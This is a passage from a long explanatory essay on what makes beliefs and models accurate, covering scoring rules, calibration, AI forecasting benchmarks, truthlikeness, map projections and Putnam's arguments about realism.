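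We can see why by plotting Maria's credences in rain and no rain as a point in a square, (0.6, 0.6). The two possible outcomes are opposite corners, (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain, and the total Brier penalty is the squared distance from a point to the corner for the actual outcome. Credences that add up to 1 lie on the diagonal between those corners. The point on the diagonal nearest to Maria's, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both corners, so it gets a lower penalty whether or not it rains.

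In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce turned this geometry into an argument about belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains, he listed conditions that a measure of inaccuracy should meet, then proved that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, some credences that obey them are more accurate in every state of the world. Predd and colleagues proved a similar theorem for every continuous proper scoring rule. They also proved that if credences obey the laws, no other set does at least as well in every case. They assumed that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each credence, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) derives domination from much weaker conditions.

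The theorem also catches less obvious mistakes. Suppose someone gives 0.95 to rain before noon and 0.55 to rain at some time in the day. Rain before noon is rain in the day, so the second number should be at least as high as the first. Credences of 0.6 and 0.9 beat this pair in all three possible cases:

| What happens | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.9 | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain before noon | 0.17 | 0.205 |
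| Rain only after noon | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| No rain | 1.17 | 1.205 |

People can criticise beliefs for inaccuracy before anyone knows which state of the world is actual, and they need very little metaphysics to do it. In epistemic utility arguments, a "state of the world" is just a consistent way of marking each claim in question true or false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). A deflationist can take "it is true that it will rain" to mean only that it will rain. An anti-realist of Dummett's kind may refuse to mark claims that nobody could ever check, but has no reason to refuse to mark a claim about tomorrow's rain, which people can check.

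Dominance is a weak test, though. Credences of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain obey the laws of probability, so no other credences dominate them, but it might still stay dry. Like the consistent story in which Jane Austen was hanged, they pass every internal check, so the only way to find out that they are inaccurate is to see whether it rains.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Calibration matters to anyone who has to weigh a probability against costs, such as a farmer deciding whether to pay for frost protection.

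A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell people almost nothing, so calibration isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide which day to hang out the washing. Her average Brier penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A better forecaster says "0%" on half of the days and "60%" on the rest. If it never rains on the first group of days and rains on 60% of the second, she is perfectly calibrated too, but her average penalty is only 0.12.

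Statisticians can separate these two qualities by splitting the average Brier penalty into three parts:

penalty = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0.21 for any forecaster in this town. Resolution measures how well a forecaster sorts days into groups with different rates of rain. It is 0 for the woman who always says 30% and 0.09 for her rival.

A worse forecaster can even be better calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did. But she does better on the Brier score, where her penalties add up to about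 0.85, against 0.99 for the forecaster who gave everyone 1%.

### Only the forecasts and the outcomes

Nobody has ever observed a 70% chance of rain, only wet days and dry ones. If we called a 70% forecast accurate when the real chance was 70%, we would again have to ask what reality is ultimately like, including whether it contains objective chances or only degrees of ignorance.

In 1984 the British statistician Philip Dawid proposed the prequential principle, which avoids the question of what reality ultimately is. It holds that an assessment of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts she made and the outcomes that followed. Her method doesn't matter, nor does what she would have said if events had gone differently. If two weather forecasters give the same probabilities on the same days, they should get the same score, even if one uses a supercomputer and the other goes by the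 ache in her knee.

That seems right as a judgment of past accuracy, but it is less satisfying as a guide to whom to trust in future, for which most people would want to know about the knee. The principle also assumes that the forecasts really were forecasts, which the list of numbers can't establish. This is a practical problem for researchers who test AI systems on past events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A system that knows it is being tested in 2025, and that the testers already have the answer, can work out that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health.

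### What people have to choose

Someone who thinks accuracy is undefined can point out that a score depends on many human decisions. People have to agree on which questions to ask, how to settle each one, and which scoring rule to apply.

Settling questions is harder than it sounds. One question in a 2026 test of AI forecasters asked whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The answer came from an Office for National Statistics release on 13 August, so strictly speaking the forecasters had to predict what the office would publish. The people who settle questions also sometimes make mistakes. Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, according to Paleka and colleagues. If a random 2% of outcomes were recorded the wrong way round, a forecaster who was certain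 of rain would get the best expected score by stating a probability of 0.98, and she would then be forecasting the record rather than the weather. But this doesn't help the objector much, because the record can only be wrong about Tuesday's weather if the weather that day was different from what was recorded.

Which forecaster scores best can depend on the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions that are as uncertain as a coin toss and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. Suppose Ines predicts the rare events perfectly but has no special knowledge of the coin-toss questions, while Tom has some insight into the coin-toss questions but none into the rare events. Ines averages 0.125 and Tom about 0.10, so Tom wins with the lower score. With 10 coin-toss questions and 90 about rare events, Ines would average 0.025 and Tom 0.058, and she would win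 easily.

The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a ranking, even when everyone answers the same questions. Suppose it rains four days in a row. Anna confidently predicts rain on three of those days and confidently predicts no rain on the other. Ben gives a 50% chance of rain every day.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities of rain | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
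| Total Brier penalty | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Total logarithmic penalty | 3.15 | 2.77 |

Anna is more accurate by the Brier score and Ben by the logarithmic score. Both rules are proper, and neither contains a mistake. They rank the two differently because they differ in how heavily they penalize giving 5% to something that happened.

The objector is therefore right that "Who was more accurate overall?" sometimes has no answer until people decide how to weigh one large error against several small ones. But the same is true of "Which city is bigger?", which has different answers for area and for population, and people don't conclude that the size of cities is a matter of opinion. These choices determine which question is being asked. Once they are made, Anna's score depends on her forecasts and on whether it rained, not on what anyone thinks of the forecasts. If one forecaster gave a higher probability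 than the other to what happened on every question, she scores better under both rules, so the choice of weights doesn't affect who is ahead.

A determined relativist could say that it rained for Anna and stayed dry for Ben. Scoring needs an outcome they share, and in practice they get one by agreeing on a rain gauge beforehand. They can do this whether they think truth is correspondence, coherence or what works. This doesn't refute the relativist, but it shows how little people need to agree on to use the method. The method can't score a claim that nobody can ever settle, such as the one about distant uranium, and it doesn't measure how close a whole theory comes to the truth.

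### How well language models forecast

Language models can state probabilities, so researchers score them in the same way. Li, Li and Cong (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026) gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions that Polymarket had already settled. The models saw only the wording of each question and could not search for information. On about 1,500 questions settled after the end of June 2025, four of Anthropic's Claude models had average Brier penalties between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who ignored every question and always stated the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. The smaller of two Qwen models from Alibaba scored 0.234, worse than that forecaster.

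So the Claude models' answers reflected some knowledge of the questions, but not much. Even this may be an overstatement, because three of the four had training data that ran past the end of June 2025 and could have included some of the outcomes. The exception, Opus 4.1, nevertheless had the best score of the six.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight recent models on 287 questions, including the one about British growth. The models had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026, using news archives and web pages that the researchers had screened for later information. All eight did better with search than without it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with a score equivalent to an average Brier penalty of 0.173, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind at 0.181. Always answering 50% would have given a penalty of 0.25.

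The two models differed much more in calibration. Wang and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and compared the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. With fewer than 30 questions per group on average, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a gap of several points by chance, so this test may not be able to distinguish GPT-6 Astra's result from perfect calibration.

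The researchers, two of whom work only for a company called Raven Labs, also compared the models with Polymarket's prices on 54 questions. A price of 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar amounts to a forecast of 70%. Six of the eight models were about as accurate as the market. But on roughly a quarter of all the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, whether or not they could use search. In one case, every published forecast overestimated a film's opening earnings, and the models followed them.

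Part of the error in such forecasts comes from how confident the systems are, and people can correct that without giving the systems new information. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of tests by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a formula fitted to past results that raises or lowers each stated probability. The formula cut the average Brier penalty on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

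Whether AI systems now match the best human forecasters is in dispute. In each of Metaculus's four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best AI systems. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison relied on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* made the same point, though the company sells superforecasters' services. On 5 September an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some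 of the best human forecasters*. One cup is a small sample, and luck affects the results of such contests.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), uses the institute's data to compare entries with the market. For questions taken from betting and forecasting sites, the organisers supplied a market price or crowd forecast from ten days before the forecasts were due. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Repeating the supplied number would have equalled or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard. An entry can therefore rank well without adding any information to the forecast supplied.

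Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score on these questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. The institute converts penalties to a 100-point scale using the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, and harder questions had been added. The superforecasters' penalty on each question already settled did not change.

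## How can one false model be more accurate than another?

The office heating model leaves out the draught by the window, so it is strictly false. Almost every useful model simplifies its target like this, but some of these false models are much more accurate than others.

Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, distinguishes two ways to evaluate a person's accuracy. We can score the probabilities she gives, as the Brier rule does, or rank the claims themselves by truthlikeness, which is how close they are to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates truthlikeness with the number of planets in the solar system. There are eight, so "there are nine planets" and "there are nine billion planets" are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth. A false claim may even be closer to the truth than a true one.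 "The number of planets isn't nine" is true, but arguably gives less information about the solar system than the false claim that there are nine.

### Popper's definition

The philosopher of science Karl Popper believed that science aims at truth and makes progress, but also that its theories are probably all false. These beliefs are consistent only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. In a passage quoted in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016), Popper says he wants to be able to claim with a good conscience that Einstein's theory of gravity may not be true but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

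His definition, from the early 1960s, compares what follows logically from each theory. A false theory has true consequences as well as false ones. For example, "there are nine planets" implies the falsehood that the number of planets is odd and the truth that it is greater than five. According to Popper, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B in either of two cases:

- A has all of B's true consequences and some more, without any extra false ones.
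- A lacks some of B's false consequences, without adding any others or losing any true ones.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that neither case can arise if both theories are false. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give a short version of the proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*.

1. Suppose A has a true consequence t that B lacks. Because A is false, it also has some false consequence f. Then "t and f" follows from A, and it is false because f is false. It doesn't follow from B, because t would then follow from B too. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
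2. Suppose instead that B has a false consequence g that A lacks. Let f again be a false consequence of A. In standard logic "if f, then g" is true whenever f is false, so it is true here. It follows from B, because g does. It doesn't follow from A, because A implies f and would then imply g as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

Adding a truth to a false theory therefore also adds a falsehood, and removing a falsehood also removes a truth. For example, adding "the Earth has one moon" to "there are nine planets" also adds the falsehood "there are nine planets and the Earth has one moon". So on Popper's definition, "there are nine planets" is no closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets".

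According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded that a precise definition wasn't necessary. He was also tempted to count only a theory's true consequences. But then adding any new claim to a false theory, however silly, would make it more truthlike. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

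### Distance from the truth

Tichý and the Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen started again from similarity, asking how much the world would have to differ from the way it is for a theory to be true. Tichý used a toy example in which a day is hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. This gives eight possible kinds of day, and the distance between two of them is the number of features on which they differ. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, a forecast of "hot, rainy, not windy" is at distance 1 from the truth, and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" is at distance 3.

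Some forecasts don't specify every feature of the weather. "It will be hot" fits four kinds of day, at distances of 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the truth, so we need a rule for combining those distances. Taking the average gives 1. The true but empty forecast "it will be hot or it won't" fits all eight kinds of day and averages 1.5. The false but informative forecast "hot, rainy, not windy" has a distance of 1, so it is closer to the truth than the empty one, as it should be.

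But averaging also gives some odd results. "It will be hot or dry" says more than "it will be hot or dry or windy", and both are true, but the more informative forecast scores worse, averaging 1.5 against 1.43. Ilkka Niiniluoto, another Finnish philosopher, proposed a rule that avoids this by averaging the distance of the nearest possible day with the sum of all the distances. His rule puts "not hot, not rainy, not windy" at 3 and "not hot, not rainy" at 3.5, so adding a third mistake can improve a forecast that already contains two. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner concluded that there is apparently no objective way to choose among the many possible rules.

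### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

A forecast that specifies all three features needs no such rule, because it fits only one kind of day. Miller found a problem that affects even these forecasts. Suppose again that the day is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A predicts that it will be rainy and windy but not hot. Theory B predicts that it will be none of the three.

Miller introduced two new words. A day is "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither.

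| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Theory A | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Theory B | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Someone who describes the weather as hot, rainy and windy will find one mistake in A and three in B. If they describe it as hot, minnesotan and arizonan instead, they will find three mistakes in A and one in B. Both descriptions give the same information, since a listener who hears "not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan" can work out that the day will be rainy and windy but not hot. Translation doesn't affect truth, since A and B are false in both vocabularies and a perfect forecast makes no mistakes in either. But it reverses which of the two false theories is closer to the truth.

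Logic alone doesn't favour either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" may seem artificial to us because its definition contains "if and only if". But someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan", and would find our word just as artificial.

Miller later extended the argument to theories that predict numbers. Suppose two offices are both at 20 °C. One model puts them at 22 °C and 22 °C, and another puts them at 21 °C and 19 °C. The second model is closer for each office. But an engineer could record two other quantities, from which she could recover both temperatures: the difference between the offices, and the first temperature minus half of the second. The first model is wrong by 0 and 1 on these quantities, and the second by 2 and 1.5, so the first model is closer on both. The first temperature minus half of the second has little use, but the difference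 between the offices is worth knowing because it determines which way heat will flow.

### Which mistakes should count

One reply to Miller is that some concepts are more basic than others. Rainy days share effects such as fuller reservoirs and slippery roads, whereas minnesotan days, which are either hot and wet or cool and dry, have little in common. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science would reveal which words name genuine properties. If so, a model's accuracy depends on its mistakes about those properties.

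Defenders of this reply must claim that one set of concepts is objectively more basic than others, which many anti-realists deny. The reply also makes closeness hard to estimate. Suppose a forecaster learns that it is rainy and windy but not whether it is hot. If "rainy" and "windy" are the basic concepts, she can be sure that A is closer than B, because the two theories agree about heat and A is right about everything else. But if "minnesotan" and "arizonan" are basic, B is closer if it is hot, so she has to find out which concepts are basic before she can compare the theories. Barnes, in *The language dependence of accuracy*, tries to avoid the question by granting Miller's point and comparing theories by the soundness of the measurements that produced them. Britton, in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, replies that nobody can solve the problem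 without saying when properties are the same, which is a question of metaphysics.

Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, bases his answer on how scientists handle measurement error. He replaces "hot" and "not hot" with numbers, 1 for a typical hot day and −1 for a typical cold one, and does the same for rain and wind. To get a number for "minnesotan", he multiplies heat by rain. A mistake about heat therefore produces mistakes about "minnesotan" and "arizonan", so counting all three would count the same mistake three times. Eyre corrects the penalty for these connections. In the original vocabulary, A is wrong by 2 about heat alone and gets a penalty of 2² = 4, while B is wrong by 2 about all three features and gets 12. After the correction, the penalties in Miller's vocabulary are also 4 and 12.

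The calculation assumes that errors about heat, rain and wind are equal in size and independent of one another. Eyre concedes that a different assumption would reverse the ranking. The calculation is still progress, because people can investigate how errors arise. For example, a faulty thermometer doesn't usually affect the rain gauge. But estimates of error change as instruments improve, so the penalties do too. Eyre accepts this and doubts that science has any use for a timeless measure of closeness to the truth.

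Another reply is that closeness to the truth always depends on the question being asked. "How many of hot, rainy and windy did the forecast get right?" has a different answer from the same question about hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, therefore rejects Miller's demand that closeness to the truth must survive translation. This seems right for a weather forecast, where people know what they want to find out. It is harder to accept for someone who, like Popper, wants to say that physics as a whole has moved closer to the truth. If two groups of scientists use different basic concepts and neither set is better, each group may rank its own theory as closer, and there is no way to determine which group is right.

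### Flat maps of a round Earth

Map-makers face the same choice. No flat map can keep all the distances on a globe to scale. Every point on the equator is about 10,000 km from the North Pole along the surface. On a flat map that kept these distances to scale, the equator would be a circle with a radius of 10,000 km and a circumference of about 62,800 km. The real equator is only about 40,000 km long, so the map would show it as too long.

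The Mercator projection, which Gerardus Mercator published in 1569, preserves angles, so a sailor can draw a straight line between two ports and follow its compass bearing. But it stretches lengths more the farther they are from the equator. At 60° north it doubles lengths and so quadruples areas, and it stretches most of Greenland even more. Greenland therefore looks about as big as Africa, although Africa is about fourteen times larger. An equal-area map shows the true ratio but distorts angles, which makes it a poor guide for the sailor.

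The question of which map is more accurate has no answer until somebody says what the map should get right. Then anybody can test it. To test areas, a geographer can measure Greenland and Africa on each map and compare the ratio of their areas with the ratio from land surveys. Mercator's map fails this test badly, and the equal-area map passes. If she tests angles, the results are reversed. But not every comparison depends on the choice of property. A careless copy of Mercator's map that puts Iceland in the Mediterranean is worse than the original for areas, angles and distances.

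### A late bus

Even when people agree on the quantity that matters, they have to decide how to add up the errors. Suppose a bus is on time on Monday and Tuesday and 10 minutes late on Wednesday, and a very simple model predicts the same delay every day. Which delay should it predict?

| Predicted delay | Total absolute error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 + 100 = 100 |
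| 3.33 minutes | 3.33 + 3.33 + 6.67 = 13.33 | 11.1 + 11.1 + 44.4 = 66.7 |

Absolute error is the size of the difference between prediction and outcome, and by this measure the best constant prediction is 0. Squaring makes one large error count for much more than several small ones, so the best constant prediction becomes 3.33, even though the bus is never 3.33 minutes late. In general, the median, the middle value when the outcomes are in order, minimises average absolute error, and the mean minimises average squared error.

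The two measures suit different people. A passenger who wants to know what delay to expect on a typical morning is better off with 0. A manager who multiplies the prediction by three to get the total delay needs 3.33, because 0 would wrongly give a total of zero. A model that used traffic reports to predict 0, 0 and 9 would beat both constant predictions on both measures, with a total of 1 on each.

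### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that people should ultimately judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker (2020) points out in *Model Evaluation* that trying to confirm that a model is true is usually misguided, because scientists typically know from the start that it isn't. They sometimes deliberately misrepresent what they are modelling, for example by leaving out a process they know is real to find out how much it contributes.

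Parker distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability. A model is adequate in a single use if its user achieves her purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve theirs. In one of her examples, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause, to predict whether the water at certain places will exceed a dangerous level within 48 hours. The model is adequate if forecasters who follow their usual methods in their usual circumstances are very likely to get this right.

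So a model's adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the target and the goal. A set of equations can be very accurate but too complicated for its users to extract an explanation. A simplification can magnify errors in the data forecasters use, so the same model might work well with better data. When Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated a model of the Rhine delta in 2014, they needed it to be accurate enough about floods and droughts and fast enough to compare many water policies. A model can also be adequate for one purpose but not another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

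Critics worry that this approach turns accuracy into usefulness. If a thermostat reads two degrees high and so saves fuel, it seems adequate for that purpose. The same example was a problem for William James's theory of truth. Lusk and Elliott (2022) strengthen the worry in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, where they argue that scientific assessment may have to include goals traditionally placed outside the pursuit of knowledge.

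Parker avoids James's problem because she keeps adequacy and accuracy separate. An accurate model's results should fit good observations of its target wherever anyone tests it. A model can be adequate and still fit some observations poorly, because large errors in its different parts can cancel out. She can therefore say that the thermostat is adequate for saving fuel but inaccurate about the temperature. She can also use accuracy to explain adequacy, since the surge model may be reliable partly because it represents the physical processes behind surges accurately enough.

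Parker considers the objection that her view obscures the value of accuracy. She agrees that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but replies that a slow or unmanageable model can keep scientists from achieving their aims just as surely as a wrong one. This is convincing as advice about which model to use, but it helps less when nobody knows what the users will want. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy can be a poor test when the people who produce data are not the people who use it. These producers can still report how large the errors are in each respect and let users decide which ones matter.

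### Relative to a measure

Someone who thinks reality is subjective may take all this as proof. People choose the concepts, the property, the error measure and the purpose, so accuracy seems to be whatever they want it to be.

But a matter is opinion-dependent only if people's opinions determine the answer. We can test this by keeping the measure the same and imagining that opinions change. If every sailor came to believe that Greenland is as large as Africa, Mercator's map would still exaggerate Greenland's relative size about fourteenfold. By contrast, if everyone came to enjoy liquorice, "liquorice is tasty" could no longer be wrong. Choosing a measure only settles which question we are asking, as it did with the forecasters' scores.

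The objector can reply that the choice of measure is a matter of opinion. This is partly true, because what people want from a model depends on what they care about. But if a sailor wants to hold a steady compass course, it is a fact of geometry that a map that preserves angles will help him and an equal-area map won't. The objector has a stronger case against anyone who claims that one false model is more accurate than another without saying in what respect. Miller's argument shows that there may be no fact about which is more accurate in that unspecified sense, unless some concepts are more basic than others.

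Someone who can choose the error measure can also mislead people without saying anything false. A bus company could try twenty error measures on its timetable predictions and publish only the one that makes them look best. The published figure would be correct, but passengers could still learn very little from it about when the bus will come. They can guard against this by asking the company to name the measure before it sees the results.

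## Does what exists depend on the concepts used to describe it?

In Miller's weather example, both vocabularies gave the same account of the actual weather. Putnam argued that the choice of concepts can also affect how many things there are, a view he called conceptual relativity.

He imagined a tiny world that contains three individuals, a, b and c. The obvious answer to "How many objects are there?" is three. But in the 1910s the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski developed mereology, a theory of parts and wholes, on which any two things make up a further object, their sum. A follower of this theory will count seven objects in the same world:

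a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c, a+b+c

Each of the three individuals can be in a combination or out of it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The empty combination doesn't count as an object, so there are 7 objects. With ten individuals there would be 1,023.

*Putnam, Languages and Worlds* (Raatikainen, 2001) collects the passages in which Putnam drew his conclusions from this example. Putnam called the two ways of counting "Carnap's language", after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and "the Polish logician's language". They differ on more than the number of objects. If a is red all over and b is black all over, "Some object is partly red and partly black" is false in Carnap's language but true in the Polish logician's, where a+b is such an object.

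Putnam thought it senseless to ask how many objects there are apart from any choice of language, but he didn't conclude that people can give any answer they like. Someone who has chosen Carnap's language has to answer three, because that is how many objects there are in that language's sense of "object", and an answer of five is wrong in both languages.

### Questions inside a language

Putnam took this idea from Carnap. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) distinguished two kinds of question about what exists. People ask internal questions within a language whose rules they have already accepted. They can find out whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk by looking, and whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred by calculating. External questions are about the whole system, such as whether there is really a world of physical things or whether numbers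 are real. Carnap thought philosophers had argued over external questions for centuries without success because these questions have no true or false answers. He thought they were practical questions about whether to adopt a certain way of speaking.

Facts can still influence such a decision. Carnap's example is the way physicists describe positions in space. Every measurement gives a whole number or a fraction, so no experiment would conflict with using only those. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which is not a fraction, so physicists who gave up numbers like √2 would have to give up ordinary geometry too. Experience matters more in choosing the number of dimensions. If people confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that balls sometimes move out of sealed boxes, four dimensions might be a better choice than three. Carnap takes evidence of this kind to show that a language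 is efficient or fruitful to some degree, but not that it is true.

On this view, "How many objects are there?" is an internal question with a definite answer in each of Putnam's two languages, and "Do sums really exist?" is a request for a decision. Many philosophers reject the distinction, mostly because of Quine, according to Bird (2003) in *Carnap's internal and external questions*. Quine denied any sharp line between adopting a language and adopting a theory, since people revise both in light of experience. Bird thinks Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's main points untouched. It is also unclear what Carnap was distinguishing. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's proposal that a Carnapian framework is simply a natural language such as English.

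Raatikainen makes a simpler objection, that mereology is a theory and not a language. A person can use the word "part" and every other word the Polish logician uses, and still deny that a and b have a sum. Getting from three objects to seven requires the further claim that every two things have a sum. If Raatikainen is right, the two sides disagree about what exists, and at most one of them is correct.

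This works if both sides mean the same thing by "there is". Putnam thought they didn't, because he held that "exists" and "object" have many uses and no single absolute meaning. If he was right, two people could use the same words and mean different things by them.

### Three coins in a bag

Many realists reply that the two counts describe the same facts in different words. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Ernie looks into a bag of three coins and reports three objects, and Maxi corrects him and reports seven. Perhaps Ernie uses "object" only for ordinary objects, while Maxi also uses it for combinations of them. Ernie could then translate Maxi's claim as "there are three coins, and there are seven ways to select one or more of them".

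Putnam anticipated this reply. He compared it to treating the world as dough that people can cut into different biscuits, and asked what the parts of the dough are. Neither answer a realist might give is neutral, because listing all seven combinations sides with the Polish logician and listing only the three individuals sides with Carnap.

The reply still partly holds. Ernie and Maxi agree that there are exactly three coins in the bag, and they agree on where each coin is and what it weighs. That is enough to test any ordinary claim about the bag, even without a neutral list of everything in it. But it can't satisfy a realist who thinks there must be a single correct list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* points out that treating the world as dough means giving up the idea that it had a structure before anyone cut it.

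Realists have answered in different ways. Eli Hirsch thinks the dispute is merely verbal, because Ernie and Maxi each speak the truth in their own language, and he thinks this is compatible with realism. Peter van Inwagen objects that the two descriptions are incompatible, so they can't be equally good. Theodore Sider accepts that "there is" could have many meanings, but argues that one of them fits the structure of the world best. He thinks the question of whether three coins make up further objects is as substantial as the question of whether there is life on other planets. It seems much harder to investigate, though, because we might find signs of life with a telescope, whereas Ernie and Maxi expect the same results from every test of the bag.

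### Reassigning every word

Putnam's earlier, more technical argument against realism is known as the model-theoretic argument. It concerns how words come to refer to particular things, the question Lawson and Field raised. One version relies on a permutation, a rule that assigns an object to each object without using any twice.

Suppose a room contains only Felix the cat, a mat and a cherry. Felix is on the mat, and only the cherry is red. Suppose we then reinterpret every word, putting the mat in place of Felix, the cherry in place of the mat, and Felix in place of the cherry.

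| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | the mat |
| "the mat" | the mat | the cherry |
| "the cherry" | the cherry | Felix |
| "is red" | applies to the cherry | applies to Felix |
| "is on" | relates Felix to the mat | relates the mat to the cherry |

"Felix is on the mat" is true on both the usual interpretation and the new one. On the new one, "Felix" refers to the mat, "the mat" refers to the cherry, and "is on" relates the mat to the cherry. "Felix is red" is false on both, since on the new one "Felix" refers to the mat and "is red" applies only to Felix. Sentences with "not" and "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Something is red" keeps its truth value because the permutation covers every object in the room.

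You can't tell the two interpretations apart by watching the room. When Felix jumps off the mat, "is on" no longer relates Felix to the mat on the usual interpretation, and by the same rule it no longer relates the mat to the cherry on the new one, so the sentence becomes false on both. Three objects have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place, so there are five deviant interpretations of this kind. With ten objects there are more than 3.6 million.

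Another version of the argument makes false theories true. "The cherry is on the mat" is false, but it would be true if "the cherry" referred to Felix. More generally, a consistent theory describes some possible arrangement of things. If the actual world contains enough things, we can pair each thing in that arrangement with a different actual one and make the theory true by reinterpreting its words to match.

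Putnam used these results to present realists with a dilemma. An ideal theory, one that passes every test people could ever devise, has an interpretation on which everything in it is true. A realist can accept that this interpretation is as good as any other, but then "cat" has no definite reference, which seems absurd. Or the realist can insist that the ideal theory might still be false because its words really refer to something else. Putnam thought this absurd too, because he couldn't see what could make an interpretation the correct one other than meeting every possible test.

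### Causes and natural properties

Putnam argued that we can't settle what "cat" refers to by replying that cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. He called this reply "just more theory", because a permutation can reinterpret "cause" along with every other word in "Cats cause people to say 'cat'". The sentence then stays true while "cat" still refers to the wrong things.

Lewis argues in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this answer confuses meeting a condition with making a description of the condition true. If an airline requires bags to weigh less than 20 kg, a passenger can't comply by redefining "kilogram" so that "my bag weighs less than 20 kg" is true. Similarly, the causal reply requires "cat" to actually have the right causal connection to cats, not just that a sentence about causes be true on some interpretation.

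Putnam thought this begged the question, since the realist assumes that "cause" already refers to the right relation. David Lewis conceded that a realist can't win this debate, because any answer has to use words and the challenger can always ask what fixes their reference. But he thought a realist could lose the debate and still be right. Causes could fix what "cat" and "cause" refer to even if nobody can prove it to an opponent who questions every word.

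Michael Resnick used Tarski's theorem to support Lewis's distinction. Putnam's argument requires the theory itself to be able to express every condition on an interpretation. One such condition is that the interpretation should make every sentence of the theory true. By Tarski's theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can express this, so at least one condition isn't just more theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers seem to side with Lewis and Resnick, although Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have since defended more sophisticated versions of Putnam's argument.

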